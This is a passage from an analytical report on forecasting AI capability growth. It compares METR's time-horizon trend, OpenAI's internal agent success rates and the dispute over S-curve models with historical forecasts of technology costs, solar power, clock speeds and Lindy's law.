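Estimates of how long a task takes a person depend heavily on who that person is. METR's professionals were new to each task, as a newly hired contractor would be. On some real repairs to METR's own software, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone would explain most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of between two and seven. OpenAI doesn't say whose time it estimated, so this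 adjustment may be too large.

The rest of the gap may come from real failures. An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's November edition reports that agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run on their own, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Yet Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. An agent that often fails can still save time if its user can quickly spot the failures.

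### An error in the level or in the growth rate

If benchmarks overstate what AI can do by a constant factor, forecasts based on them are early by a constant amount of time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly than its benchmark scores, the forecasting error keeps growing. Naam thinks this is happening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

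Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to settle this. OpenAI's November edition gives success rates for March and October. Over that time, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long.

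A line through each month's two figures, plotted as the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, gives a rough time horizon at any success rate.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this estimate, agents at OpenAI improved almost as fast as METR's trend at 50% success but hardly improved at 80%, which is what Naam found. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. In METR's tests, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate.

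The bottom row is the least reliable because it extrapolates from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Failures on short tasks may also have causes that better models can't fix, such as a request that leaves out information the agent needed. If one request in six has this problem, no agent will succeed much more than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon will stay short however capable the models become. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

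The doubling time matters a lot to anyone who expects AI to work without supervision. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month requires 9.3 doublings, which would take about three years if each doubling takes four months and almost 15 years if each takes 19 months.

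## How long growth trends last

A forecaster who extends a trend through nine more doublings assumes that it will last that long. Cost trends in other technologies have often continued for decades, and official forecasters have repeatedly been too early in predicting that solar power would level off. Other trends stopped within a few years. Early measurements seldom show whether a trend will last, which is the main difficulty in a dispute over METR's time horizons.

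### Trend forecasts for other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with the actual figures.

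Two simple formulas did well at forecasting costs. In a generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the forecasts were similar because production usually grew exponentially. If total production doubles every two years, a 20% fall per doubling is the same forecast as a 20% fall every two years. The forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

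A third formula combined the two laws. Its extra flexibility let it fit the noise in past data, so it matched that data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their final comparison.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

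y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and adds it once for every year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate because the cost doesn't return to its old path after an unusual year. The second comes from misjudging μ, and it grows faster as the forecast looks further ahead. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) when K is 0.15, the value for solar modules.

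| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.5 | Factor of 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the formula implied, apparently because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. After they corrected for this, their figures for solar modules imply a median price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

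For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, progress showed no significant tendency to fall short of the trend. Beyond that, it was slightly slower than forecast, though there was less data. Damping improved forecasts of the business and economic series in the M competitions, but there was little reason to damp these cost trends in the first decade. Cost forecasts were also more accurate when they used longer histories. AI has been different so far, since the trend in time horizons starting in 2024 predicted GPT-6 Astra's time horizon better than the trend starting in 2019 did.

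Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the average yearly improvement, both measured in natural logarithms. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is improving faster than any of their 53 technologies did, so applying this relationship to it means extrapolating beyond their data. The relationship gives a typical forecast error of a factor of three after 17 months. The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of four over the 17 months between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary error by this standard.

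The hindcasts probably make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which ones to leave out. The data also measure costs, which may behave differently from AI capabilities.

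### Solar power and the forecasts that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes projections every year in its World Energy Outlook. A well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compares the IEA's solar projections with what happened. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the chart shows that the IEA's main scenario projected that yearly installations would stay at about their current level. Installations then grew rapidly, and the IEA projected another nearly flat line from a higher starting point.

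The 2015 edition of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* forecast that yearly solar additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2018 edition forecast a steady decline in additions until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The agency eventually raised its forecasts sharply. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* compares the growth forecasts it made in 2020 and 2022 for all renewable power.

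The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to a study of every edition of its outlook from 1993 to 2022, reported in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Like the XPT's superforecasters, the agency did well on slow-moving quantities and badly on a fast-growing one. But its main scenario assumed only the policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it was not strictly a prediction.

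Extending the solar trend also gave a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024, solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its total energy. Growth did slow, but far later and more gradually than the agency had projected.

Scott Alexander gives a similar example in his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations repeatedly and wrongly projected that the fall would soon level off.

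### Trends that did stop

Alexander also describes a trend that ended. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached that speed in 1976. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 7,200 km/h, but going faster was no longer worth the money.

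Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly because the chips became too hot. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a more than hundredfold increase, but the fastest in 2024 ran at only 6.2 gigahertz. Intel had expected the design it was using in the early 2000s to reach about 10 gigahertz.

Computers kept improving because manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead of making each one run faster. By 2010, a forecast that extended the trend in clock speed would have been badly wrong, and much less accurate than one that extended the trend in calculations per dollar.

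### Why early data can't locate a turning point

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has the formula

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here K is the ceiling (not the volatility in Farmer and Lafond's model), r is the initial growth rate and t0 is the turning point, when x reaches half its ceiling. Before the turning point, each year adds more than the last, and afterwards each year adds less. The growth rate at any moment is

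r · (1 − x/K)

If a quantity follows a logistic curve and is now at 1, its growth rate is 0.99r with a ceiling of 100 and 0.999r with a ceiling of 1,000, where r is the rate it would have with no ceiling. A forecaster would have to measure the growth rate to within less than 1% to tell which ceiling applies.

The factor 1 − x/K also gives the ratio of the quantity to the exponential curve it started on. At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity's growth rate is 10% lower than at first, and the quantity itself is 10% below the exponential. At the turning point, it is exactly half the exponential value, or one doubling behind. According to METR, the error bars on its time horizons have typically extended a factor of two in each direction, and further for recent models. With errors that large, a single measurement could not reliably reveal a slowdown, even at the turning point. Several measurements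 together would be more reliable, but they share many of the same tasks and therefore some of the same errors. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

Fast growth leaves little time between the first signs of slowing and the turning point. A quantity that initially doubles every four months takes only about 13 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

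METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data, partly because it sees no sign that growth is slowing, and partly because small differences in data from the early part of the curve can produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

Epidemiologists had the same problem with Covid-19, though they understood the process much better. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. The model matched past cases well, and growth had already begun to slow. Yet it gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would make active cases peak, and a 74% chance that growth would slow but remain exponential. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% estimate was wrong.

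Castro and colleagues generated artificial data without gaps or noise and used only the growing phase. A wide range of futures still fitted, so better data would not have solved the problem. A visible bend in a curve is therefore weak evidence that growth is nearing a ceiling, since growth may settle at a slower exponential rate.

### The dispute over METR's trend

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published by University of Pennsylvania researchers in February 2026, argued that METR's apparent exponential was an S-curve about to level off. Later results have different implications for the paper's two models.

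The first is a single logistic curve fitted to the time horizons. Its turning point fell in June 2025, so growth on this curve was already slowing when the paper came out. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. METR had estimated horizons of about two hours for the leading AI models of spring and summer 2025, which puts the ceiling at roughly four hours.

Alexander replied that the next model was far above the projected curve. He ranked the paper first in a list of mistaken S-curves, ahead of the forecasts for solar power and birth rates. METR's estimates of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview mostly support him.

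METR's new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about six hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice that, but its confidence interval starts at five hours, so that result alone did not rule out the curve. The confidence interval for Mythos is entirely above six hours, which is much harder to reconcile with the curve.

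The second model treats AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning that developers add through further training. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. This model's projections nearly matched those of METR's exponential until early July 2026, so the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos could not show which of the two was more accurate.

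GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon was about 40 hours. METR's seven-month doubling trend predicts about 10 hours for September 2026, and a curve that followed this trend until July and then flattened predicts no more than that. Even allowing for the new tasks and the wide error bars, this result also counts against the second model.

The researchers' fitting method helps explain why their single curve flattened so early. They minimised squared errors in the time horizons themselves, whereas METR fits the logarithms. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold is an error of just over three minutes, so it affects their fit less than a ten-minute error for o3, which is only 9% of o3's horizon. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the few most recent models.

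The researchers acknowledged that comparing their models with METR's was unfair because the methods differed, that they had tested their models only on the data used to fit them, and that their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's. Nagy and colleagues' failed formula had the same weakness.

They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. This more modest point has held up better than their forecast, since METR's long-run trend also missed the later results, predicting slower growth than occurred. They do not appear to have answered Alexander. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and they still write in its abstract that the turning point has passed.

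Alexander's list is itself biased, because it includes only people who expected a trend to flatten sooner than it did. Intel made the opposite mistake when it predicted 10-gigahertz processors, expecting a trend to continue longer than it did.

### Working from known limits

Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand what produces it. Farmer and Lafond do this for electricity from coal. Fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend, so the electricity would still cost about 40% as much even if everything else became free. Better efficiency can't help much either. Power stations already turn about a third of coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that to two-thirds would be a spectacular improvement, but it would only halve the fuel they need, and solar modules make twofold progress in about seven and a half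 years.

This reasoning works because the limit applies to every way of burning coal. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, but raising clock speeds was only one way of making computers faster. Forecasters can easily mistake a limit on one method for a limit on every method, as people did when they expected a shortage of text to stop AI from improving.

Knowing that growth has a limit may also help little in predicting when it will end. The size of the population limits how many people an epidemic can infect, but forecasters can't tell from that limit whether the epidemic will end in April or October. Alexander uses epidemics as an example of a process that forecasters can predict because they understand it, but Castro and colleagues could not say whether Spain's cases were about to peak.

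Forecasters can estimate how long AI companies can keep multiplying their spending on compute, but not how much each further increase will improve AI capabilities. Alexander adds that nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, or why scaling laws work. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that time horizons can become infinite, there may be no upper limit to estimate.

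### New methods that take over

Aircraft speeds rose for decades, although no single type of engine improved for that long. A series of S-curves can look like one exponential if each new method takes over as the last one levels off.

If abilities multiply, as the Pennsylvania researchers assume, their growth rates add. Suppose base ability doubles once a year and reasoning ability doubles twice a year. Their product then doubles three times a year, or every four months. If base ability stops improving, the product doubles every six months, and if reasoning ability then stops improving too, growth ends. A third method that doubled once a year would restart growth. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption needs much more testing.

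Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence that a new method took over. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only the earlier data each time, and scored each curve on later results. On three measures, including METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

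None of the eight curves levels off, although some could have captured a change to a slower steady rate. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up but provides little evidence about whether it will later flatten. It also covers only one change of method, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

Both sides of the dispute accept that individual methods eventually stop producing gains. The Pennsylvania researchers assume that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is. Alexander expects a trend that has already survived changes of method to survive more of them. Farmer and Lafond's results give his view some support, because the cost trends they studied also included sudden changes, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

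But someone has to invent each new method, and past inventions don't guarantee the next. If a breakthrough of the necessary size arrives at random once every three years on average, there is a 37% chance that none will come in the next three years. The idea of stacked S-curves is also hard to refute. A forecaster can explain continued growth by a new method and a slowdown by the lack of one, so the idea is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster says in advance which to expect.

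### Expecting a trend to last as long again

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first or second half of the trend's life. More generally, if a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it will last at least y more is

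a / (a + y)

Alexander dates the present AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The rule gives an even chance that it will last until at least 2033 and a 22% chance that it will end within two years. These estimates depend heavily on when the trend began. Time horizons have grown faster since about 2024, and a forecaster who treats this as a new trend has only three years of history.

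| Further years | Chance of lasting, if 7 years old | Chance of lasting, if 3 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 10 | 41% | 23% |

The rule fails when the observer knows something about the process. An 80-year-old woman, for example, doesn't have an even chance of living to 160. AI training runs could become unaffordable within seven years if spending keeps growing at its present rate, so the spending trend is less likely to last than its age suggests. People also don't choose random moments to ask how long a trend will last. They start asking once it has become impressive or seems to be weakening. A trend can also end because growth speeds up, as the trend that began in 2019 arguably did.

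Even so, the rule shows how a forecaster could allow for a trend ending unpredictably. Suppose a 40-hour time horizon doubles every four months, the trend is three years old, and growth stops completely when the trend ends. The rule gives a 60% chance that the trend lasts another two years and the horizon reaches 2,560 hours, or about 15 working months. It gives a 25% chance that the horizon is 320 hours or less by then, and a 10% chance that it is 80 hours or less. The median forecast stays on the trend, and the risk that growth stops widens the range below it. A forecaster who allowed for the same risk by halving the growth rate would predict 320 hours as the most likely outcome, although the rule gives a 75% chance of exceeding it.
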